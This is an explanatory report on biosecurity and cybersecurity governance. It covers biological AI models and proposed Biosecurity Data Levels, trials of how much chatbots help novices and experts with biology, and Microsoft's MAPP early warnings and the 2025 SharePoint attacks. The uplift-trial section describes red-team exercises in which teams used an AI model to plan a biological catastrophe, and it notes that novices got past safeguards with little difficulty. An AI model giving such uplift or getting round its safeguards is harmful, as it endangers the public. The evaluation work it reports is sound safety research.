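Biological AI models and chatbots are starting to merge. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) describes scientists combining biological models with general-purpose AI and with agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a combined system can do more than the model at its centre, and may give help that the model alone would have refused. OpenAI has also trained one of its general models further on biology. The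 resulting chatbot for life scientists is better at useful biology than the original model, according to the company's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card*.

### Leaving viruses out of the training data

A biological model learns patterns from the sequences it trains on, so it has little basis for predictions about kinds of organisms missing from that data. ESM3's developers used this as a safety measure, leaving proteins from viruses out of the training data for their well-known protein model. Evo 2's developers did the same with their well-known model of whole genomes, leaving out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the large group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

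*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exclusions made ESM3 noticeably worse at tests involving viruses and left Evo 2 poor at predicting how well altered versions of human viruses would function. Later training on public data partly reversed the effect in Evo 2.

Such an exclusion also makes a model less useful for designing vaccines against human viruses. It depends on each developer's goodwill, since another developer can train a model on the same public sequences. The American funding policy of July 2026 does little to prevent this, because it exempts most computational research that involves no listed country or partner. The White House is also encouraging more training on scientific data. Axios reported that its Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, aims to build AI systems from very large scientific datasets.

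### The Biosecurity Data Level proposal

In February 2026 Bloomfield and colleagues proposed controlling the riskiest biological data before it reaches any developer. Their scheme sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by how much each type would probably help an AI model learn something dangerous. The name is modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated.

| Level | Data it covers, in general terms | Who gets access | Main controls |
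|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below | Anyone | None, or optional monitoring |
| 1 | Basic sequences and structures from viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users under managed access | Download records, limits on bulk copying, a stated purpose |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics behave | Users with a verified identity | Physical security keys, hidden marks that help trace leaked copies |
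| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Users whose project has approval | Analysis inside a secure computing environment |
| 4 | Variants more dangerous than those known in nature | Users who pass screening in advance | The same, with the strictest identity checks and records |

Researchers using the secure environments for the top two levels never receive the raw data, as in the Africa Group's plan for the WHO system. English health researchers already study patient records this way. If someone trains an AI model on the most hazardous data, the operator should keep the finished model inside the environment. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that existing environments can handle large AI training runs, and that suitable new ones would be expensive to build. They want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories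 can comply.

The vast majority of biological data would stay at level 0, but a much smaller share of the data that outbreak scientists use would. Level 1 covers new sequences from any virus that infects people or animals, including ordinary seasonal flu, and today anyone can download such sequences from GenBank anonymously. Most people affected by the scheme would therefore face its lightest restrictions, something like GISAID's registration.

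The rules would apply only to newly created data, partly because nobody can recall what is already online. The scheme could therefore slow future gains in AI capability, but it would not reduce the capability that existing data can provide. How much it would slow those gains depends on whether future models need new laboratory measurements of what viruses do, or can predict the same things from sequences alone. The scheme assumes that the measurements matter most. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that several models already predict how well a virus will function this way, and say they would have to revise the levels if the approach generalises.

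The proposed scheme is designed to avoid several problems from earlier attempts to control research. In 2012 nobody had a way to send the details of the bird flu papers only to approved readers, and the journals already had the manuscripts. Under the new scheme, a lead scientist would classify the data before collecting any, and the bird flu results would probably have gone into level 4. (Michael Imperiale, who sat on the board that reviewed those papers, co-wrote the version of the proposal in *Science*.) An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, because NIH funds much of the research and may be too close to the scientists to judge it neutrally. The rules would also bind privately funded laboratories, unlike most American research policies.

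Governments can choose whether to adopt the scheme, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that it will not work in the long run unless every country with major biology laboratories adopts it. A laboratory in a country without the rules could produce similar data and post it publicly.

### Would the scheme have slowed the response to COVID-19?

The obvious objection to data access controls is that scientists needed coronavirus data immediately in January 2020. The blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this objection, though it otherwise strongly praises the proposal. Bloomfield and colleagues say policymakers should lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a "significant and ongoing" outbreak, because sharing data in real time does so much good then.

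Whether this would have been enough in 2020 depends on when the exemption would have begun. Officials had reported only a few dozen cases when the genome of the new virus went online on 11 January, and the WHO did not declare an international emergency until 30 January. An exemption triggered by that declaration would have come 19 days after the genome. The genome itself would have been level 1 data, so a vaccine maker that already had an account could have downloaded it at once. But the first measurements of how the virus infected human cells would have been level 3 data, which requires approval for each project, and a 19-day wait for them could have done serious harm.

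Approval can take much longer than that. NIH's committees for access to human genetic data sometimes take months, and scientists have complained that the decisions seem arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal, although a deadline that is reasonable in a normal year may be too long in an epidemic. Starting the exemption automatically, for instance when a laboratory reports a cluster of human cases of a new virus, would be safer than waiting for officials to agree that an outbreak is significant.

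The exemption has another gap, which is harder to close. It would free data on the virus causing an outbreak, but not necessarily data on related viruses. NIH and Moderna could choose a vaccine design in two days because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses. The gap would have made little difference in 2020, since the older data would have been open anyway, but it will matter more as the rules cover more of the useful data. In an emergency, approved laboratories would already have that data, while those that joined the effort late would have to apply for it.

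So the objection is a good argument for a fast, broad exemption, but a much weaker one against having levels at all. Lifting the restrictions during an outbreak would also reduce security only slightly, because many laboratories would already have the virus itself.

### Trials with novices

Chatbots are easier to test than biological models, because researchers can give a chatbot to some people and not to others. Until recently, few had done so on any scale. In a RAND study that began in the summer of 2023, 15 teams planned attacks, some with chatbots and some without, and RAND found no significant difference in the quality of their plans. Anthropic was the only one of seven leading AI companies to have reported a trial of this kind by July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). That trial had eight to ten people in each group.

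Three much larger trials appeared in 2026, all comparing novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 people, most of them undergraduates, spend eight weeks in a real laboratory on harmless tasks that stood in for work with viruses. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested an unreleased Amazon model. They asked 527 people with a little relevant education to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Of these participants, 139 worked on biology.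 Specialists graded the plans, and nobody carried out any part of them.

| Trial | Novices | Result | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory work | 153 | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | With AI, 0.24 to 2.62 times as likely to finish |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer tasks | 57 | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | 2.63 to 6.87 times |
| Gupta and colleagues, biological attack plans | 139 | No material uplift | Significance test at the 5% level |

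The main result of the laboratory trial depends on the nine people who finished, four with AI and five without it. The completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, but the margin of error is so wide that AI might have more than doubled the chance of finishing or cut it by three-quarters. The organisers had expected far more people to succeed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biologists, security specialists and people with a record of accurate forecasting to predict the outcome. On average, they predicted that 27% of participants with AI and 12% of those without it would finish.

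Other results from the same trial suggest a modest benefit. About 69% of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so roughly six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned ones.

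The participants' opinions were consistent with a limited gain from AI. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, probably because a video can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like or how to hold an instrument. As the weeks passed, people with AI came to find it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Novices clearly did much better with AI on the computer tasks, outscoring experts without it on three of the four sets of problems for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The chatbots often did better alone than when novices used them, so many novices were not getting the most out of the AI. Safeguards did not hinder the novices much, since almost 90% reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted.

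These two trials differ as one would expect if the main obstacle is hands-on skill, which is hard to pass on even to someone working at the same bench. This obstacle may not be permanent. Both trials used models from 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn that theirs does not show what newer models, or models connected to laboratory equipment, could do.

Amazon's result is reassuring partly because of how Gupta and colleagues defined uplift. They counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both among people who used AI from the start and among people who used it to improve a finished plan. These strict conditions prevent false alarms but can miss a real gain. One average estimate of the chance of mass casualties from the AI-assisted biological plans was 2.6%. A fivefold rise to that level, from about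 0.5%, would have fallen far short of the required ten percentage points. Only the radiological plans met all the conditions, and Amazon says it changed the model before release and found no material uplift in a second test.

### Newer models and trained scientists

AI companies also test their models before release, and their newest results cover stronger systems than those in the large trials. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a limited group, along with Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards for general use. In the system card for Mythos 5, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic describes an exercise in which six biologists with doctorates each worked with a partner skilled at using AI. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to defend crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the six biologists specialised in plant disease.

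Two of the three pairs without a specialist produced better plans than all three pairs with one. If specialist knowledge made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the generalists would happen by chance one time in five. The ranking is therefore no evidence that generalists do better, but it suggests that the AI made up for much of the specialist knowledge they lacked. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but no team tested this.

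Anthropic repeated the exercise with a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and five biologists. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. In Anthropic's separate tests of how much the model could help with weapons, biology experts gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, which means that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert gave it the top score, which would have put it level with a world-leading specialist. The testers found that the model offered overconfident plans and rarely produced new ideas, and that people who knew the subject caught more of its mistakes.

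*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from such a model than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no such pattern, but nearly all their participants had so little experience that the trial could hardly have detected one.

In an exercise closer to an attack, five teams of three used Mythos 5 to plan a biological catastrophe. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic concluded that the model cannot replace most world-class experts, but that it can probably speed up a well-funded expert team developing a new biological weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success. Anthropic said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

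These exercises are in some respects much weaker evidence than the large trials, because they involved a handful of people, had no comparison group of biologists working without AI, and were directed by the company that sells the model. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, points out that the company's decision depends heavily on labour-intensive human exercises like these. On the other hand, Anthropic had a commercial reason to find less risk than it did.

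OpenAI reached a broadly similar view of its own products. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it treats all three versions of the July 2026 model as "High" capability in biological and chemical risk. Notebookcheck reported the same rating for the later GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reserves a higher rating, "Critical", for more dangerous models. These ratings determine which safeguards a model needs and do not measure uplift.

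Fable 5's safeguards also affect health research. When someone asks the model about virology, toxicology or molecular design, it passes the request to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says this currently makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research. The company plans to give vetted researchers fuller access.

### States and expert partners

The large trials tested novices, but the partners in international health research are usually institutes like the one in Wuhan, with trained staff, equipment and government money. Most people in the laboratory trial were stopped by a lack of hands-on skill, which such an institute already has. It can also obtain materials and repeat a failed experiment for years. A finding that chatbots give novices little help at the bench is therefore useful for deciding whether to release a chatbot to the public, but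 it provides almost no evidence about what a state laboratory would gain from it.

Anthropic's exercises come closer because they involved people with doctorates, but the participants produced written plans rather than doing laboratory work. No large published trial has measured how much AI helps experienced scientists with dangerous laboratory work or comparable tasks in a laboratory. Such a trial would be difficult to run because experts are scarce and differ greatly in skill, and a task hard enough to challenge them may be too dangerous to set. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written after the trial with 153 novices, recommends starting work now on new designs for expert studies. It also recommends running trials about every six months, because careful studies take longer than the gap between model releases.

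There is even less evidence about how much biological AI models help the people who use them. The results for Evo 2 and ESM3 cover the models' predictions and do not show how much more a virologist can achieve with them than with older software. The models most likely save a skilled team from testing many designs that would have failed. No one has measured how much time this saves or whether it would matter to a weapons programme.

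How much a state would gain also depends on the AI it already has. An account on a closed model may give it capabilities earlier than a downloadable model would, but this would usually add little to a long weapons programme unless the closed model could do something the downloadable one could not do at all. A small group with less time and money could gain more from early access, but it is also less likely to be an official partner.

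A state might gain offensive biological capability without being a partner in health research. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced government would have a significant chance of gaining access to the unrestricted biological abilities of Mythos 5, for example by stealing the model's weights. Refusing accounts to foreign scientists would not prevent such a theft.

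## Microsoft's early warnings to security firms and the 2025 SharePoint attacks

Anthropic's plan to give vetted researchers fuller access to its AI models resembles a programme that Microsoft has run since 2008. Each month Microsoft tells selected security firms about flaws in its products shortly before it publishes the fixes. The firms use the warning to protect their customers, but if a firm passed it to hackers, they could exploit the flaws before customers could fix them. Microsoft expelled a Chinese member for breaking confidentiality in 2012, suspected at least two others in 2021, and investigated the programme again in 2025 after Chinese hackers attacked its SharePoint software.

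### How the warnings protect customers

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of the month. Attackers study each fix to work out which flaw it repairs, then attack customers who have not installed it. When Microsoft (2008) announced the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), it said that attack code sometimes appeared within hours of a release. Many customers take much longer than that to install fixes. Microsoft's November 2026 blog post *Vulnerability shielding* says that 38% of critical exposures remain unpatched for more than five days.

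A security firm can cover part of this gap. If it knows about a flaw, it can set its antivirus program or network filter to block attempts to exploit the flaw, even on a computer without the fix. Without early warning, the firm would start writing this protection at the same time as attackers started studying the fix.

In mid-2025 the programme had about 100 members, at least 19 of them Chinese, according to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025). Most learned of the flaws 24 hours before the monthly release, while a smaller group of vetted firms learned of them up to two weeks before. Members receive technical details and occasionally proof-of-concept code.

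Microsoft's current rules require each member to sign a non-disclosure agreement, sell products that actively protect Microsoft's customers, and write its own protections instead of buying them. A member may not make or sell tools for attacking networks. After each release, it must report which flaws it covered and what its products detected.

Microsoft also learns from the members. In a 2019 notice reprinted in Net Services Group's *Microsoft Launches a New Recognition Program for MAPP Partners*, the company said members had sent it 430 reports of flaws and nearly 158 million threat indicators, or signs of possible attacks, in six months.

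### The 2012 expulsion and the 2021 Exchange attacks

In May 2012 Microsoft announced that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network security company, had broken its non-disclosure agreement. *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) said that Microsoft had removed the firm from the programme and strengthened its controls. *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (Claims Journal, 2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, said that the firm had disclosed information that exposed a major flaw in Windows. This is the best-documented leak from the programme, because Microsoft investigated it, named the firm and published its conclusion. Wee did not say whether the firm had acted deliberately or whether anyone had used the information in an attack.

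The 2021 attacks did far more damage, but the evidence of a leak is weaker. Hackers broke into tens of thousands of organisations through flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software. Microsoft blamed a Chinese espionage group that it calls Hafnium. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft suspected at least two Chinese members of the programme of leaking details of the flaws. Microsoft has never publicly named the firms or published its evidence against them.

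Microsoft has also removed Chinese firms from the programme for reasons unrelated to leaks. It removed Huawei in 2019 and Qihoo 360 in 2020, after the United States placed them under export controls.

### The SharePoint attacks

SharePoint is a program for storing and sharing documents. In May 2025 Dinh Ho Anh Khoa, a researcher at the Vietnamese security firm Viettel, broke into it at a hacking contest in Berlin and won $100,000. Such contests pay researchers to reveal flaws to the software's maker instead of selling them to attackers. The Zero Day Initiative, part of the security company Trend Micro, ran the contest. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Microsoft SharePoint ToolPane Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) shows that Microsoft received a report of the flaw on 29 May.

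The dates of Microsoft's notices to its partners come from Dustin Childs, the initiative's head of threat awareness, as reported in Babu's Reuters article *Chinese hackers may have found SharePoint flaws via alert*. The dates of the attacks come from Microsoft and from the security firm Check Point, whose observations appear in Help Net Security's *Microsoft pins on-prem SharePoint attacks on Chinese threat actors*.

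| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-May | Contest demonstration in Berlin |
| 29 May | Microsoft receives the report |
| 24 June | First notice to partners |
| 3 July | Second notice |
| 7 July | Third notice; first known attempts to exploit the flaws |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases its first fix, which proves incomplete |
| 10 July | Check Point sees another isolated attempt |
| 17 to 19 July | Large waves of attacks |
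| 19 July | Microsoft warns the public about the attacks; complete fixes follow |

Reuters at first counted about 100 targets. Within a month, more than 400 government agencies and companies were known to have lost control of a server. One of them was the National Nuclear Security Administration, which designs and maintains American nuclear weapons. The attacks affected only organisations that ran SharePoint on their own servers, not customers of Microsoft's online version.

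Microsoft (2025) attributed the attacks to three groups. It identified two, which it calls Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, as Chinese state hackers who specialise in espionage and stealing intellectual property. It had only moderate confidence that the third, Storm-2603, was based in China. From 18 July, Storm-2603 used the flaws to spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

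### Did the warnings reach the attackers?

Childs told Reuters that "the likeliest scenario" was that someone in the programme had used the notices to build the attack. He did not know which firm was responsible. He suspected a Chinese member but called this speculation. His main evidence was that the first known attempts came after Microsoft had told its partners about the flaws and one day before it told everyone else.

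By a rough calculation, the timing of the attacks multiplies the odds of a leak by about four. About 53 days passed between the contest and the first fix, and partners had information for the last 14. If attackers had found the flaws by themselves and were equally likely to strike first on any of those 53 days, the chance of their starting in the last 14 would be about 26%. If they had relied on a leaked notice, they would have had to start in that period. An initial estimate of a 20% chance of a leak would therefore rise to just under 50%.

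Even this probably overstates the evidence for a leak. Attackers working without leaked information would have needed time to find the flaws, so their first attempt was more likely to come late in the period than early. If they could not have been ready before the last four weeks, the timing would only double the odds of a leak.

The dates also make a leak more plausible from a firm that was warned early than from one that was warned late. The three notices went out 14 days, five days and one day before the fix, which matches the different amounts of warning that members received. If the leak came from a firm that heard only on 7 July, the firm would have had to pass on the details, and the hackers to build and use an attack, within hours. This is possible, especially if the notice included working code. Microsoft has not said which notices its Chinese members received.

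Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?* quotes a second argument by Childs from the technology site The Register. He said that on 7 July the attackers already had a method that got round the fix released on 8 July, as if they had known what the fix would be. But Microsoft linked the attempts of 7 July to the original flaws, and separately identified the related flaws that its first fix had left open. The attackers may therefore have found their way round the fix after 8 July, when anyone could study it.

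Experts who spoke to The Wire China also found it suspicious that several groups attacked at once, since this suggests a common source. Yet Check Point saw only single attempts on 7 and 10 July. Microsoft gives 7 July as the earliest date for the activity as a whole, but does not say that all three groups were active that day. Even if they were, one group could have found the flaws and shared them with the others.

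### Other explanations

The contest organisers kept the method private, but the audience learned that SharePoint had a serious flaw, so attackers knew where to look. Skilled hackers then had about seven weeks to search for it. Some people outside the programme also knew the details, including the researcher and the contest staff, and any of them could have leaked information or had it stolen. There is no public evidence of such a leak or theft.

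AI has made independent discovery easier. Satnam Narang, an engineer at the security company Tenable, pointed out that the researcher Soroush Dalili had used Google's Gemini chatbot to help reproduce the attack. Narang thought the hackers might have done something similar. Dalili's result shows that a specialist could reproduce the attack with a chatbot's help, but reproducing a known attack is easier than finding a flaw for the first time.

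BornCity's *Microsoft restricts China's early access via MAPPS to vulnerabilities* raises another possibility by linking to reports that Microsoft used employees in China to maintain SharePoint. Staff who repair a program may learn about its flaws before any partner does. From at least 2003, the Chinese government could also inspect Microsoft's source code at centres meant to reassure it that the software contained no hidden means of spying. Microsoft said in 2025 that it had long since closed the centres in China and that nobody had visited one since 2019, so they are an unlikely source for this attack.

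The incomplete fix explains much more of the damage than a leak does, whatever happened before 8 July. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025) cites Microsoft's statement that the July release had only partly addressed the flaws. Pearson's Reuters report, *Microsoft knew of SharePoint security flaw but failed to effectively patch it*, says a spokesperson also confirmed that the first fix had not worked. The large waves of attacks began nine days after the release, so a customer who had installed the fix at once could still be hacked. More attacks followed when someone published working code online to exploit one of the remaining flaws.

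A leak could have helped a few attackers start early and perhaps given them longer to look for weaknesses in the fix. Attackers after 17 July did not need a leak, because by then they could learn what they needed from the published fix. If there was a leak, it therefore probably gave attackers a head start of one to two weeks. That could be very valuable against a single government ministry, but it accounts for few of the 400 known victims.

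Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) revealed on 25 July that Microsoft was investigating a possible leak, citing people familiar with the inquiry. In August a Microsoft spokesman, David Cuddy, would not discuss the findings and said only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause". The company had published no result by early December 2026. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the details of the suspected leak, and called cybersecurity a common challenge that countries should address through dialogue.

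### China's rule on reporting flaws

In July 2021, a few months after the Exchange attacks became public, three Chinese government bodies jointly issued a regulation on software flaws. Its best-known rule requires companies to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Other rules resemble coordinated disclosure elsewhere. For example, researchers may not publish details before the software's maker has had a reasonable chance to release a fix, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. According to the security newsletter Risky Business, the government said it wanted an accurate index of flaws and wanted to stop companies from neglecting repairs.

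A Chinese member of Microsoft's programme may face a government demand for details that its agreement with Microsoft forbids it to disclose. It could lose its membership for breaking the agreement, but a company based in China has much more to fear from defying the Chinese state.

It is less clear that the regulation requires a member to hand over Microsoft's notices. The law firms Han Kun and Garrigues list the two-day deadline among the duties of suppliers, who must report flaws in products they provide, though news reports often say the regulation covers any company or researcher who finds a flaw. On the law firms' reading, an antivirus company would not have to report a flaw in SharePoint, because SharePoint is Microsoft's product. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, says that network operators must report too, which could include a security firm that uses Microsoft software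 on its own network.

A member that heard about a flaw 24 hours before the fix could wait until the two-day deadline to report it to the ministry, and by then the flaw would already be public. The rule creates a more serious conflict for firms with five days' or two weeks' notice, which would have to report the flaw before the fix came out. The rule can't explain the 2012 leak or the 2021 Exchange attacks, because it did not exist yet.

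Chinese firms have other reasons to pass on flaws. A 2017 law obliges them to cooperate with national intelligence work. Twelve of the 19 Chinese members also serve as "technical support units" for a flaw database run by the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service. Ten of those hold the top rank, which requires at least 20 submissions a year, three of them critical. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from a Washington research institute, says that many companies reportedly submit flaws voluntarily for financial benefits. A firm could meet its quota with flaws it found itself, so belonging to both schemes gives it an opportunity and an incentive to leak Microsoft's warnings but doesn't prove that it did.

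### What happens to the reported flaws

There is better evidence that Chinese intelligence uses software flaws it learns about through official channels. In 2017 the American security company Recorded Future compared the severity of flaws with when they appeared in China's national database. It concluded that the Ministry of State Security had probably delayed publishing some of the most serious ones and passed them to its hacking teams. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the American security firm SentinelOne, found that the ministry can also see the reports companies file under the 2021 rule.

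Leaked messages from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, show executives discussing whether they could get the details of a flaw from the Ministry of Public Security. The security company Qi An Xin, whose subsidiary belonged to Microsoft's programme, owned 13% of i-Soon. The messages do not show that i-Soon received these details or that the details had come from Microsoft.

Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups had exploited more zero-days after the reporting rule took effect. It suggested that the rule might let parts of the government stockpile flaws for attacks. Risky Business commented that nobody had yet found solid evidence of this. The rise may also have had other causes.

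The evidence makes it likely that a serious flaw reported to the Chinese state could reach its hackers. There is much less evidence on whether members of Microsoft's programme reported what Microsoft had told them in confidence.

### Sending a description instead of code

Microsoft limited the information it gave its Chinese partners in July 2025 and confirmed the change on 20 August. It stopped sending proof-of-concept code to firms in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments". Those firms would instead get a general written description when the fix became public.

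The FDD brief says the decision appears to confirm a leak. But a company might reasonably tighten its rules because a leak was possible, even if none had happened. Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese cyberattacks at ETH Zurich, said that the programme had been under suspicion for years and that Microsoft was probably under pressure because of the unusual attention to Chinese hacking.

Microsoft has since relaxed the timing slightly. Under its rules as of July 2026, firms with reporting duties get general information six hours before the release, but still no code. Applicants must also disclose any duty to report flaws to third parties.

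| Level of membership | Notice before the release | Open to firms with a duty to report flaws? |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Yes, but without proof-of-concept code |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | No |
| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | No |
| Validate | By invitation; members test Microsoft's guidance | No |

In November 2026, Microsoft's list of partners in the programme still included at least ten Chinese firms, among them Alibaba, Baidu and Antiy Labs.

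Shortening the notice probably does more for security than leaving out the code. Working code saves an attacker the effort of turning a description into an attack, but that effort is shrinking. Microsoft said in November 2026 that attackers can now use AI to turn a flaw into a working exploit within hours, so a detailed description sent two weeks early would be dangerous even without code. A general description sent six hours early gives attackers very little time before the fix is published, and they can then probably learn more from the fix than from the description. The original arrangement of July 2025 was safer still, because it gave no advance notice.

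Customers of the Chinese firms are worse off, because the firms have at least 18 hours less than before to prepare and cannot test their protection against Microsoft's code. Some of these customers are outside China, since members such as NSFOCUS and VenusTech have large international businesses. Neither Microsoft nor the firms have published figures on how many more attacks have succeeded as a result.

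The loss has probably grown with the number of flaws. Microsoft's July 2026 release fixed 622 flaws, three times the previous record of 206 set the month before, according to the training organisation SANS (2026). Six hours would give a firm about 35 seconds per flaw. Firms need to write protections for only some of the flaws, but a general description makes it harder to work out which ones matter most.

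Specialists disagree about whether Chinese firms should be in the programme. Cary called the restriction a "fantastic change" because the firms have to respond to their government's incentives, though he also thought Microsoft should be able to protect its users in China. FDD wants other American companies to shut Chinese firms out of similar schemes. Before the change, Adam Kozy, who runs a consultancy on Chinese hacking, thought keeping Chinese firms in the programme was useful because it gave the United States a better view of what China could do. He also complained that nobody seemed to check which members behaved responsibly.

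Kozy's complaint points to a weakness in the new rule, which sorts firms by the laws they are subject to rather than by their conduct. The rule takes away most of the warning time even from an honest Chinese company, and it can still give five days to a dishonest firm in a country without a reporting law. Microsoft says it also takes confidential steps to prevent misuse and removes firms that break their contracts. It could test individual members by sending each a slightly different version of a notice and seeing which version turned up in an attack, but it has not said whether it does this.

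Attacks on SharePoint have continued. When Microsoft released its July 2026 fixes, hackers were already exploiting at least two of the SharePoint flaws they covered. Chinese members had not received early code for a year by then, so the hackers either found these flaws another way or got the details from another source.

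## Security testing tools and the attempt to control their export

Companies that sell software for rehearsing cyberattacks check who their customers are, much as Microsoft checks the security firms that receive its early warnings. The best-known product is Cobalt Strike, from the American company Fortra. Security teams use it to simulate intrusions and test how well an organisation detects and responds to them. Criminals and government hackers have used pirated copies in real attacks since the mid-2010s. Governments have tried to restrict exports of such tools since 2013, but their first rules could have stopped researchers from reporting flaws to companies abroad.

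### How pirated copies spread

Fortra vets everyone who buys a licence for Cobalt Strike, its security testing tool, and requires them to obey export controls and limits on use. These checks did little to keep the tool from attackers, because they did not have to buy it. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) describes how criminals steal and alter older versions. Britain's National Crime Agency says that criminals have downloaded such copies from illegal marketplaces since the mid-2010s, so the piracy began before Fortra bought the product in 2020 (The Record, *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*).

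The copies were common by 2020, when researchers found Cobalt Strike on 1,441 of the servers that attackers use to control hacked computers, and Metasploit, a free testing tool, on another 1,122. Together these made up a quarter of the control servers the researchers found, according to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*.

According to Microsoft, criminals used a pirated copy of Cobalt Strike to attack Ireland's public health service in 2021 and took over more than 80% of its computer system. Others attacked the government of Costa Rica. By April 2023 Microsoft had linked the types of ransomware that criminals spread with pirated copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in at least 19 countries. Some of those attacks may not have involved Cobalt Strike, since criminals can also spread the same ransomware in other ways. Microsoft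 had also seen hackers working for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran use pirated copies.

### The campaign against the copies

On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York let Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share warnings about cyber threats, disrupt servers that criminals used to run pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, Fortra's security testing tool. The three could then ask internet providers to take the servers offline. SecurityWeek reported that their lawsuit targeted 16 unnamed people, including members of the Conti and LockBit ransomware groups. The lawsuit included copyright claims because the criminals had altered code that belonged to Microsoft and Fortra.

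In the last week of June 2024, police forces from seven countries targeted 690 internet addresses that hosted pirated copies. By the end of the week, 593 of them, or 86%, were offline.

Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* (2025) reported that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike in use had fallen by 80% in two years. It said that Fortra and its partners had seized more than 200 web domains and were taking down servers, on average, within a week of detection in the United States and within two weeks worldwide.

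Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks malicious servers, recorded a slower decline. The table combines its *Botnet Threat Update* reports for both halves of 2024 and the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Sliver and Havoc are free testing tools that attackers also use.

| Malicious control servers found | Cobalt Strike | Sliver | Havoc | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2023 | 5,628 | 800 | 140 | 15,226 |
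| January to June 2024 | 3,348 | 665 | 163 | 14,248 |
| July to December 2024 | 3,737 | 495 | 192 | 13,720 |
| January to June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 | 458 | 17,258 |
| July to December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 | 515 | 21,425 |
| January to June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 | 357 | 14,952 |

Between late 2023 and early 2025 the number of Cobalt Strike servers fell by 27%, much less than the 80% drop in pirated copies that Fortra reported. The two figures can differ because a criminal can run several servers with one pirated copy. The table also starts three months after the court order, so it would miss any immediate drop. But Fortra gave a percentage without the counts behind it, and it has a commercial interest in showing that the campaign worked.

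Spamhaus detected no lasting effect from the police operation. Its count of Cobalt Strike servers rose by 12% over the next six months, probably because attackers can rent new servers easily. The largest fall came much later, in the first half of 2026, when the count dropped by 68%. Spamhaus could not say whether the campaign had caused this or attackers had changed tactics.

### Did attackers switch to other tools?

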